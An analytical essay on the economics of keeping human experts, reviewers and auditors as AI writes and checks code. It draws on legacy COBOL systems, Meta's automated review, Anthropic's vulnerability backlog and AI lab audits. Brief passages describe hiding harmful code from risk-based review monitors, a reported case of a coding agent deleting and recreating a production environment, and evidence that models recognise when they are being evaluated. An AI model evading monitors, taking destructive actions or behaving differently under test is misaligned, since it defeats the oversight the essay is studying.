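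General skills, such as reviewing code for security flaws, are useful to many employers, so companies worry about training people whom rivals then hire. Gary Becker argued in *Human Capital* (1964) that employers in a competitive labour market won't pay for general training, because trained people can earn its full value elsewhere. Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke showed in the late 1990s that employers may still pay for some general training if it raises workers' output more than their pay. This can happen when changing jobs is difficult, or when other employers can't tell how good someone is.

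Suppose training in code review raises a person's output by $40,000 a year and their pay by $25,000, so the employer keeps $15,000. If a quarter of the trained people leave each year, they stay for four years on average, and the employer gains about $60,000 from each. It won't spend more than that on training someone, even though the training adds $800,000 of output over a 20-year career. If rivals poach so many people that half leave each year, the limit falls to $30,000. A respected certificate or other public proof of skill helps the reviewer but lowers the limit further, because rivals then know whom to hire.

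### Contractors and calling people back

A company can also dismiss its expert and hire a contractor when it needs help. If an old system needs 300 hours of expert work a year, a contractor at $150 an hour costs $45,000, far less than the $250,000 cost of an employee. But after a few years, the contractor may be the only person who understands the system. If a newcomer would need 1,000 paid hours to learn it, switching would cost $150,000 at the same rate. The contractor could then charge an extra $37,500 a year over a four-year contract before switching would save the company money.

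Alternatively, the company can hope that its former expert will come back in an emergency. If calling them back would avoid a share r of the loss, keeping them on the payroll makes sense only if

p × L × (1 − r) > c

ignoring the expert's fee. If r is one half, the break-even loss doubles to $25 million. The value of r depends largely on how quickly the damage happens. A returning expert could do a lot of good if a pension system has started overpaying people by a few dollars a month, but would probably arrive too late for a six-hour failure of a shop's checkout. It also declines over time, as people retire or forget the details and the system changes.

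Workers replaced with AI may not come back on their old terms. SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports a survey by SHL, a company that sells employment tests, of people whom an employer had replaced with AI and then asked to return. Of these, 51% wanted a substantial raise, 42% wanted written guarantees of job security, and 8% would not return at all.

But the survey's US figure is implausibly high. Of the Americans who took part, 19.1% said this had happened to them, which would be about 30 million people if it held for all US jobs. The Associated Press describes AI-related cuts as affecting tens of thousands of people (Bussewitz, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...*, 2026). Many respondents must have understood the question loosely or answered carelessly. SHL also surveyed only people with jobs (SmarterArticles, *AI Rebounding*,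 2026), so it missed retired experts, who may be the hardest to bring back.

### When AI can explain the code

Coding agents can read a whole codebase and answer questions about it within minutes. If an ordinary engineer with an agent could prevent three quarters of the failures that the expert would, the expert's p falls from 2% to 0.5%, and the break-even loss rises from $12.5 million to $50 million. The expert also loses bargaining power, since the company has less to lose if they leave.

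But agents also let companies change their systems more often. If a company makes four times as many changes and the risk of each change stays the same, it has four times as many failures to prevent, and p is back at 2%. So AI that explains code reduces the need for experts only if it lowers the risk of each change faster than the number of changes grows.

An agent's explanations also depend on what people have written down. In March 2026, one of several incidents on Amazon's shopping site involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, according to Amazon. Someone who knew the system well might have noticed that the advice was out of date.

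A company will find it hard to tell whether AI has replaced an expert, because the written records are most accurate on the day the expert leaves. If a tenth of the accurate records go out of date each year and nobody corrects them, about 5% are wrong after six months and 41% after five years. A six-month trial could therefore go very well even if the AI would do badly later, when more of the records are wrong.

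### What old benefit systems cost in 2020

US unemployment insurance provides some evidence of what can happen when an organisation keeps a system that is hard to change. All states once ran their benefit systems in COBOL, but 22 had replaced it by 2020. *COBOLing Together UI Benefits* (Navarrete, 2026) compares those states with the 28 that still used COBOL.

The pandemic strained every system at the same time. New claims in each remaining week of 2020 exceeded the pre-pandemic weekly record, and Congress changed who could claim and how much they got. Navarrete used daily data on credit and debit card spending from February to December 2020 to compare how far spending fell in each group of states after the emergency declaration of 13 March, relative to its earlier level.

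Spending fell by 4.1 percentage points more in the COBOL states. But these states leaned Democratic, and people there were more cautious about COVID-19, so they might have spent less anyway. Adjusting for how each state voted in 2016 reduces the difference to 2.8 points, and further adjustments leave it between 2.4 and 2.8. The share of benefit claims paid more than 70 days late rose by 2.1 points more in the COBOL states.

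The spending effect seems large for such a small difference in delays. Navarrete cites research by Ganong and colleagues, which found that the $600 weekly supplement to unemployment benefits raised total spending by 2.7%. Card purchases make up about half of consumption, so a 2.8-point fall in card spending is roughly 1.4% of the total, or half the supplement's effect. Navarrete notes that the official figures leave out time people spent trying to file a claim, and that some people may have given up. Even so, other differences between the states could explain part of the result.

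This study uses COBOL as a proxy for old systems in general. The language can do everything a newer one can, and before the pandemic the COBOL states had a smaller share of very late payments. But their systems often contained tangled code that was hard to change, and some had awkward websites that didn't work on phones. Several COBOL states looked for programmers at the same time, and there weren't enough even after some came out of retirement to help. Calling people back can fail in this way when everyone tries it at once. However, Navarrete's evidence of the shortage comes from news reports, and the study doesn't measure how many programmers each state had or needed, so it can't show how much an extra COBOL programmer would have been worth.

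Navarrete estimates that the old systems reduced US output by at least $40 billion, in 2019 dollars. The estimate covers only April to July 2020 and leaves out spending that cards rarely capture, such as housing and health care. An earlier version of the paper, Navarrete (2024), put the loss at $105 billion, so the figure depends heavily on how it is calculated.

Replacing the systems would have cost much less than the estimated loss. Wisconsin signed a contract in 2021 that would cost $16.5 million if the state renewed it every year, and at that price all 28 states could have modernised for about $460 million. Even at ten times that price, the total would have been less than an eighth of the loss.

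One likely reason more states didn't replace their COBOL systems is that the agency running the system bears so little of the loss. The $40 billion comes to about $1.4 billion per COBOL state. If a crisis this bad happens once in 50 years, the expected loss is about $29 million a year per state, and replacing the system for $16.5 million pays for itself in seven months. But if the state government loses only five cents in tax for each dollar of lost output, its own expected loss is $1.4 million a year, and the project takes more than 11 years to pay off. The agency's budget doesn't shrink when local shops sell less, so if it considers only its own finances, the project never pays off.

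National governments can help close this gap by paying for the work, since they recover more of the benefit. But Congress also has reasons to save money, and in 2023 it cut planned grants for modernising these systems from $600 million to $200 million.

### What companies have done

A company that bears the cost of its own mistakes may turn back to experienced engineers, as Ford did. Over three years, it hired, promoted or brought back about 350 veteran engineers after its automated quality systems did worse than expected. Only some of them were former employees, although headlines often say that Ford rehired all 350. *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had wrongly believed that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce a good product.

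Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said the resulting fall in warranty and recall costs was worth "hundreds and hundreds of millions" of dollars. At $250,000 each, 350 engineers cost $87.5 million a year. If the annual saving were $300 million, producing just a third of it would be enough for them to pay for themselves. The engineers check vehicle designs, but the same calculation applies to checking software. Ford pays for warranty repairs itself, so its accounts show much of the damage from poor checking.

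The evidence for software companies is thinner. The Washington Times (2026) reported in March that online retailers and financial technology companies had quietly rehired some software engineers, writers and customer service staff they had replaced with AI, but it gave no numbers. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, started recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025 after its chief executive said that cost-cutting had gone too far. According to Forkast, Klarna disputes that this was a reversal.

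Estimates of how often companies reverse AI-related cuts vary widely. In a poll of 600 human resources staff by Careerminds, which sells services for laid-off workers, 68% of organisations that had made such cuts had already refilled at least a quarter of the jobs (Tilo, *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*). TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* reports that in some studies about a third had rehired some workers or regretted the cuts. Refilling a job doesn't restore the lost knowledge unless the same person returns, because a new engineer may be just as capable but won't know why the refund rule exists.

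Amazon is the best-known case of a company reported to have tightened human checks on AI-assisted code, but the facts are disputed. It laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. In early March, its shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including one that stopped customers from checking out for six hours.

The *Financial Times* reported that an internal Amazon document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting about them. It also reported a new rule requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*). In a note obtained by CNBC, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, said the company would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the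 shop (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*).

Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers using AI. It also says the *Financial Times* corrected some of its own claims. The two had a similar dispute over a December interruption to a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their costs. The newspaper said Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had deleted and recreated the environment the tool ran in. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*.

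The layoffs may also have contributed. Several Amazon engineers told the *Financial Times* that job cuts had left their teams with a higher number of urgent incidents to handle each day, according to Briefly's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*. This is their impression, and a company changing its systems faster would probably have had more incidents even without layoffs.

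A sign-off rule like the one reported would make experts' value much easier to see. Suppose ten engineers each produce ten AI-assisted changes a week, and a senior engineer needs 20 minutes to approve each one. The approvals take about 33 hours, nearly all of the senior engineer's week. If the senior engineer leaves, work stops within days, and the manager can see the loss without estimating the chance of a rare disaster. But the rule improves safety only if the senior engineer knows the system and has time to read the changes. If they have only five minutes for each, it may mostly determine who is blamed for failures.

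Some companies are hiring more junior staff. Illingworth reports that IBM plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States and also has an AI agent that answers 94% of its staff's human resources questions. A company can therefore automate a lot of routine work and still want more beginners. Hiring juniors is also a fairly cheap way to spread knowledge of a system. If five juniors each learn part of what an expert knows, the expert's departure does less damage, provided some of them stay.

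### Liability, insurance and legal duties

Liability law can make a company count harm to other people when it decides whether to keep an expert. In the earlier example, a company that bears a quarter of the harm keeps its $250,000 expert only if a failure would do more than $50 million of damage. If the law makes it pay for all the harm, the threshold falls to $12.5 million. This works less well for small companies, because a company with $5 million in assets can't pay $50 million in damages. Its expected loss is at most 2% × $5 million = $100,000 a year, so it still saves money by dismissing the expert. Contracts often limit what software suppliers owe their business customers, which also gives suppliers less reason to keep experts.

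Insurance can protect victims of failures by small companies, but it can also remove the companies' reason to prevent those failures. Suppose a failure would cost a company $20 million, and keeping an expert who costs $250,000 a year reduces expected losses by $400,000 a year. Without insurance, the company saves money by keeping the expert. If an insurer covers everything above the first $1 million, the company's share of the $400,000 is only $20,000, so it will dismiss the expert unless doing so would raise its annual premium by more than $230,000.

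Insurers can do this only if they can tell who understands the system. They can easily ask how many senior engineers a company employs, but it is much harder to find out whether any of them could repair the payment system in an emergency. Catalini and colleagues expect pricing and insuring the results of AI work to become a valuable business in its own right. If they are right, insurers could become important employers of verifiers, because they would need people who can judge how risky a system is.

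Regulators can also require companies to keep competent people, whether or not it saves money. The table lists the main EU rules that affect this decision, with their current dates.

| EU rule | What it does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Operational Resilience Act | Makes financial firms manage the risks of their computer systems | 17 January 2025 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive | Makes producers liable for certain harm caused by defective software | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
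| AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring and credit decisions | Requires competent human oversight of the AI system | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts | Requires the same | 2 August 2028 |

The Product Liability Directive will let people claim for injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data without proving that the producer was careless. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or businesses' own losses. If the online shop's software refunded the wrong amounts, customers would need to rely on other laws to get their money back.

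The Digital Operational Resilience Act affects experts on old systems more directly. Financial firms must control and test changes to their software, assess the risks of their legacy systems at least once a year, and have a plan for leaving any supplier that supports an important function. The firm's top management is responsible for all this and must set aside money for training. The law doesn't set a minimum number of experts, but a bank that has dismissed everyone who understood its payment system would struggle to meet these requirements.

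Regulators can also hold individual managers responsible, which helps when managers leave before anything goes wrong. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022 and, the following year, fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to supervise the outsourcing adequately. His fine was small compared with the damage, but he had to pay it after leaving the bank.

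The AI Act's duty is the most explicit about people. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to support them. This duty was due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation also weakened a separate duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so companies now only have to take measures to support that understanding.

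The AI Act will probably do less for code reviewers than its wording suggests. A coding agent isn't normally a high-risk system, even if it writes software for a bank. A system that decides who gets a loan is high-risk, but the Act requires people to oversee its use, and someone can be good at questioning loan decisions without being able to read the code behind them. Companies may also comply only on paper. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that some companies point to an organisational chart and assume this proves they have human oversight.

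According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the transition rules exempt high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates unless the company substantially modifies them, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that wants to avoid the new duties therefore has a reason to leave an old system's design alone. While it does so, it will have to keep or find people who understand that system.

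## How much a small pool of reviewers and auditors can oversee

A company that keeps its experts can still give them more to check than they can handle. Their oversight capacity is the amount of software they can examine to a given standard in a given time. As the workload approaches that capacity, changes wait much longer for review. When the workload exceeds capacity, the company has to release some changes without review, review changes less carefully or make fewer of them.

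### Why delays rise so sharply

Suppose a team can review μ changes a day on average, and λ changes arrive. In the simplest model of a queue, the average number of days from a change's arrival to the end of its review is

1/(μ − λ)

The table shows what this means for a team that can review 10 changes a day.

| Changes arriving per day | Average time until review ends | Average number of unfinished changes |
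|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| More than 10 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

If a team can review 10 changes a day, going from 8 arrivals a day to 9.5 adds only 19% more work, but each change takes four times as long to get through review, including the wait. This happens because reviewers can't save idle hours from a quiet Monday for a Thursday when 15 changes arrive. At 9.5 changes a day, the team has spare capacity for only half a change a day, so it needs about 20 working days to clear a backlog of ten. If 11 changes arrive each day, the backlog grows by one a day and reaches 250 after a working year.

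The formula assumes that changes arrive at random and independently of each other, that most reviews are short but a few are very long, and that the team works like a single reviewer who takes changes in order. It also assumes that nobody skips a review, and that the workload and the team's speed stay the same long enough for delays to settle around an average. Real teams differ in ways that can make delays longer or shorter. For example, agents may submit dozens of changes at once, which lengthens the queue even if the daily average is the same.

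Teams can cut delays without reviewing faster by making changes more similar in size. If every review took the same amount of time, a team receiving 9.5 changes a day would finish each one in about 1.05 days instead of 2. Companies seem to be moving in the wrong direction, since Houck reports that the median pull request has grown by 64%.

Sharing work between teams also shortens review times. Suppose two reviewers can each handle 10 changes a day and each receives an average of 9.5. If they take changes from one shared queue instead of two separate ones, the average time from submission to completed review falls from 2 days to about 1. This works only if each reviewer can judge both teams' code, and reviewers often lack the firm-specific knowledge to do so.

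At the 655 firms Chen and Stratton studied, pull requests rose by 35.7% and the time to approval by 56.1%. The simple queue would produce these figures if reviewers had gone from about 50% of their capacity to 68%. Another 35.7% rise in pull requests would take them to 92%, and approval would then take about four times as long as it did after the first rise. The firms also spent more hours on review, so we can't work out their true load this way, but the modest delays so far are poor evidence that delays won't grow sharply.

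### Checking a sample

A team that can't review all of its code has to choose which parts to review. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) argues that requiring a person to read every line would limit agents' output to what people can review.

The simplest alternative is to pick changes at random. If a team audits a share f of all changes and detects a fault in an audited change with probability d, its chance of catching at least one of k bad changes is

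1 − (1 − fd)ᵏ

If a team reviews a random 10% of changes (f) and detects 50% of the bad ones it reviews (d), its chance of catching at least one of ten bad changes (k) is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance rises to 92% with 50 bad changes and falls to 5% with one. Random sampling is therefore useful for finding out that an agent regularly produces bad code, but it is unlikely to stop a single disastrous change. Even with ten bad changes, the team catches an average of only 0.5, and the rest reach users unless a discovery prompts a wider search.

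A team can catch more bad changes with the same amount of work if it can predict which changes are risky and review those. Meta uses a machine-learning model to predict how likely each change is to cause an incident. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model flags 10% of changes, including 60% of those that cause incidents. If the team reviews the flagged changes instead of a random 10%, each bad change has a 60% chance of being reviewed instead of 10%. With d still at 50%, the chance of catching at least one of ten bad changes rises from 40% to 97%, and the team catches three on average.

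These calculations treat faults as independent, but an agent can make the same mistake in many places. Suppose all ten faults are identical. A reviewer then either always recognises this kind of fault or never does, and the risk model gives all ten the same score. The table shows how much this changes the results.

| How the team picks 10% of changes | Ten unrelated faults | Ten identical faults |
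|---|---|---|
| At random | 40% | 33% |
| By predicted risk | 97% | 30% |

If all ten faults are identical, the risk model flags either all of them or none, so selecting by risk loses its whole advantage. But a team that finds one can search for the other nine, which is much easier than finding ten unrelated faults.

Deliberate concealment is worse still. Someone who knows what the risk model looks for can hide harmful code in a change that seems harmless, and a team that reads only high-risk changes will never see it. Random sampling gives that change a 10% chance of being reviewed, but if the disguise cuts the reviewer's chance of noticing the fault to 10%, the team has only a 1% chance of catching it. A sensible team would probably spend most of its time on risky changes and the rest on a random sample, which also shows how much the risk model misses.

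The back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, shows how hard concealed code is to find. A contributor spent more than two years earning the maintainer's trust, then added the back door in early 2024 and hid part of it in test files. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found it after noticing that logins had become about half a second slower. People monitoring software in use can sometimes catch what reviewers miss, though usually after the harmful code is on some machines.

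### What Meta did when reviewers fell behind

Meta has published one of the most detailed accounts of an overloaded review system. Over a year, significant lines per merged change rose by 105.9% and changes per developer rose by 51%. Coding agents accounted for more than 80% of the rise in changes per developer. If both figures cover the same changes, there was about 3.1 times as much code per developer to review. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

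Meta responded with a system called RADAR, which approves some changes without a human reviewer. It first excludes certain kinds of code, including open-source code and code subject to financial reporting rules. The risk model then scores the change, and an AI reviewer reads it. The AI reviewer can approve the change only if it finds no sign of danger and rates its own confidence at least 8 out of 10. Tests and other automatic checks must also pass.

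The risk Meta accepts depends on where a change came from. By default, a change written by a person qualifies only if it is among the safest 5%. Changes from an AI tool can qualify if they are among the safest 50%, provided that the instructions the tool follows have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days and people have rejected or reversed few of its changes. Changes from automated tools also go in after a delay, so that a person can still stop them.

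By the time of the paper, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes, of which 331,720 (62%) had gone into the codebase. Meta's engineers later reversed these changes a third as often as others, and the changes caused incidents one fiftieth as often. Adams and colleagues report a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to finish a change, which is impossible as written. Houck interprets this to mean that changes were finished 3.3 times faster, a reduction of about 70%.

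The safety figures are encouraging, but they mostly show that Meta can identify safe changes. In the example above, the riskiest 10% of changes contain 60% of those that cause incidents, and the other 90% contain the remaining 40%. The riskier group would therefore cause incidents at 13.5 times the rate of the other group, even if the same people reviewed both equally well. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign changes to RADAR at random. However, experts who examined RADAR's incidents apparently found none that a human reviewer would have caught, which suggests that Meta lost little by leaving people out of these reviews.

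A system like this can reduce human reviewers' workload by less than the share of changes it takes over. Suppose a team that can review 10 changes a day receives 11, so its backlog keeps growing, and software then takes over a fifth of them. The remaining 8.8 take an average of 0.83 days each, including waiting time. But if the software took the easy ones, the team might manage only 9 a day, and each change would take five days on average. Two or three extra changes a week would then make the backlog grow without limit again.

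Automatic approval also removes a way for engineers to learn about each other's code. Adams and colleagues think the trade-off is currently favourable, because RADAR handles changes unlike the ones people usually review. They warn that this could stop being true as RADAR takes on more.

### Merging without review

Meta decided which changes could skip human review, but other companies seem to have let it happen. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) describes data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. As teams went from low to high use of AI, merges with no review rose by 31.3% and the median review took 441.5% longer. Osmani thinks nobody chose this, and that reviewers couldn't keep up. Teams with disciplined engineering practices had the same problem.

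Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it benefits when managers worry about this. The 31.3% is a relative increase, so if 10% of merges had no review before, about 13% have none now. If it refers to the number of unreviewed merges rather than their share, the larger number of pull requests could explain it. Amplifying found that fewer than half of public agent pull requests had a separate human reviewer. That is a better guide to how common unreviewed merges are, though it excludes private code.

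Full review may also have been rarer before agents arrived than companies assumed. According to Osmani, Anthropic's AI review tool raised the share of the company's own pull requests that received a substantive review from 16% to 54%. Anthropic sells the tool, but the 16% figure is unflattering to the company. The other 84% of pull requests had been getting a glance and an approval, or less, so an AI review of such changes adds a check where there was hardly one.

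### Whether busy reviewers become less careful

Reviewers can also keep up by spending less time on each change. If a team can review 10 changes a day but 11 arrive, making reviews 17% shorter would bring the average turnaround to one day. Nobody outside the team would notice, because the changes still have a reviewer's approval and the queue stays short.

The best evidence that time pressure makes reviewers more lenient comes from US patent examiners, who get less time for each application as they are promoted. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) followed the same examiners as their time shrank in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* After promotion, the examiners searched less thoroughly and granted more patents, and the additional patents tended to be weaker. Code reviewers are in a similar position, because approving a change takes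 less effort than explaining what is wrong with it.

The best-known figures on code review speed come from a 2006 study at Cisco by SmartBear, which sells review tools. When reviewers read more than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. This may overstate the effect of hurrying, since reviewers also read quickly when the code is simple and has few defects to find.

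Reviewers may also become less attentive as agents improve. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searching for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If code reviewers behave the same way, they will miss a larger share of faults as faults become rarer, though they should still miss fewer in total. In 1,000 images, people would miss 35 objects when objects were common and three when they were rare.

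Unlike these studies, Chen and Stratton followed code reviewers before and after their companies adopted agents. They found no significant rise in reported bugs, so there is no clear sign yet of widespread carelessness at the firms they studied, though it could still appear as review queues grow.

Companies can test their reviewers by planting known faults. Airports do this by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that security staff watch, which keeps staff alert and shows how much they miss. A software company could plant faults in code changes it doesn't intend to release to estimate d, the detection rate, which most companies now guess. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so the estimate would probably be too high.

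### The backlog of AI-found security flaws

The search for security flaws in open-source software is the clearest case of AI producing more work than people can handle. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its strongest models to search important software for flaws. By the following month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), verifying, reporting and patching flaws had replaced finding them as the limit on progress.

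The table compares the early figures with those that Anthropic (2026) published in November. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the early figures, along with the total in Anthropic's May update, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
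| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between these dates, maintainers received about 149 reports a week and patched about 23 flaws. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even with no new reports. Many of the reports won't need a patch, because they are false alarms, duplicates or flaws that don't matter in practice. Maintainers normally have about 90 days before the details become public, so some patches were probably in progress.

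Flaws also queue for review before Anthropic reports them. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce each flaw and judge its severity. By November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed 94.2% of those. Anthropic had reported only 1,862 flaws after this review, and says limited capacity is holding back others that the firms have already confirmed. It sent another 3,225 directly to maintainers without this independent review.

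When reports are sent unchecked, maintainers have to check them. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described a scanner that gives projects free reports from the company's models. Projects have to ask for it. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes it as a service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, since many others have too many reports. Earlier in the year, some maintainers had asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

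The security company VulnCheck is much more critical. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September, although the number of possible flaws had grown by 11,813. Anthropic's figure of 629 isn't directly comparable, because it covers all the patches the company knows about. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) finds part of the criticism justified, but notes that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products.

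VulnCheck's strongest evidence concerns curl, whose lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had already closed its bug bounty because of poor reports. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that Stenberg had received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 assessed so far, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. The security firms confirmed a much higher share, 94.2%. Curl is unusually well tested, so it may have few serious flaws left, but the firms may also confirm flaws that a maintainer wouldn't consider worth fixing.

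In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for Google's Go programming language, thinks the traditional duty to answer every security report no longer makes sense. Anyone can now produce reports with a language model, so the scarce skill is telling which ones are real, and a maintainer can't rely on a stranger's judgement about that. Maintainers may do better to run the models themselves and ignore most outside reports.

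Organisations with paid engineers have handled far more flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox while testing Anthropic's model. Businesses using Claude Security, a commercial tool, patched more than 2,100 in three weeks, partly because they were fixing their own code. So the open-source backlog comes from having few maintainers and little money to pay them, as well as from the limits of human attention.

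### Why independent audits are harder to expand

A company can reassign its own engineers to code review within a week, but it can't find independent auditors that quickly. Auditors have to know the technology well without depending on the company they audit, but the people who best understand a system are usually those who built it or who hope to work for the company that did.

An audit can be nearly worthless when the auditor depends on the client. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. The auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that changed this system for a random group of factories. Their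 auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other people repeated some of the measurements. These changes cut such false reports by about 80%, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. But both groups used much the same pool of auditors, and those auditors became far more honest under the changes. A government might therefore get better results by changing who picks and pays existing auditors before it trains hundreds of new ones.

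Auditors may also have worked for their client before or want to later. In the United States, an accounting firm can't audit a listed company if one of the company's top financial executives worked on its audit for that firm in the previous year. While so few people have the skills, a similar rule for AI would exclude many of those best able to do the work.

Audits are slow as well. Suppose an AI company releases a major model every four months and an audit takes three months from the release. The report is then current for only one month before the next model replaces it. If the audit takes five months, the next model is out before the report is finished. Starting before the release helps, but only if the company gives auditors access that early. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving some outside testers only days to examine new models, while one person who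 tested GPT-4 in 2023 had six months.

### What a shortage did to accounting

Accounting has a long record of independent audits, but in recent years it has been short of staff. Fewer Americans have been studying accounting, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2022 that more than 300,000 accountants and auditors had left their jobs over two years.

Audit quality seemed to get worse at about the same time. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates the auditors of US listed companies, inspects a selection of audits each year. It deliberately picks riskier ones, so its results don't apply to audits in general. In 34% of the audits inspected in 2021, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. That share rose to 40% in 2022 and 46% in 2023, then fell to 39% in 2024. But the board was also becoming stricter, and auditors were still recovering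 from the pandemic. The share fell in 2024 without any sudden growth in the number of accountants.

Two studies suggest that heavy workloads make audits worse. López and Peters (2012), in *The Effect of Workload Compression on Audit Quality*, found signs of worse audits where many clients' financial years ended at the same time, so that auditors had to do much of their work at once. Persellin, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Auditor Perceptions of Audit Workloads, Audit Quality, and Job Satisfaction*, surveyed more than 700 auditors. On average, they worked five hours a week beyond the point where they thought quality began to suffer, and often 20 hours beyond it at the busiest time of year. The survey records opinions, and people who work long hours have a reason to say that it harms their work, but the first study points the same way using a very different method.

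The local supply of skilled people matters too. *Public Company Audits and City-Specific Labor Characteristics* (Beck, Francis and Gunn, 2018) found that audits tended to be better in cities with better-educated workforces. Such cities also differ in other ways, such as the kinds of companies based there, so a shortage of good recruits may be only part of the explanation.

For AI-written code and AI developers, the most useful lesson from accounting is probably that an overloaded auditor still signs the report. Everyone can see a shortage of auditors when it causes delays, but when the deadline is fixed, auditors gather less evidence instead, and the client and the public can't see that unless a regulator inspects the work.

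The comparison with accounting fails in some important ways. The United States has more than 600,000 licensed accountants, who learn from shared textbooks and follow detailed standards. AI auditing has neither the people nor the standards, so the same percentage shortage would do more harm. Accountants mostly examine records of past transactions, which don't change in response to being read, although a company can still mislead its accountant. Errors in those records often show up later as missing cash. An AI system can pass every test and then behave differently in a situation nobody tried. It may also recognise when it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance.

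### Auditing the AI developers

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that will soon create new demand for auditors of AI. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company will set up internal controls, work with an independent external auditor who assesses whether the controls function, and have a board committee evaluate the reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

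The companies later agreed on dates, which appear in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, choose an outside auditor, and publish a schedule for introducing technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these safeguards, and try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check its progress |

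The companies have to hire auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors will presumably check. They could end up choosing an auditor while they are still writing those standards. There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet every deadline without anyone having examined a model. The companies also hire the auditors themselves, as the factories in Gujarat did.

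Nobody can say exactly how many people are qualified for this work, because there is no licence, official register or agreed definition. Large accounting firms have plenty of staff who can check whether a company follows its own procedures. Far fewer people can judge whether a test of an AI model's dangerous abilities was sound. Many of them work for the AI companies, and others work at small specialist organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for such abilities or for deceptive behaviour. The UK government's AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, but it is a public body with its own priorities and doesn't sell audits. AVERI, a nonprofit founded by former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage, works on standards for auditing AI developers but doesn't audit them itself.

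The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI already allows for a shortage of qualified evaluators. Under the code, developers of the most capable models should use independent outside evaluators unless they have searched for qualified ones and found none.

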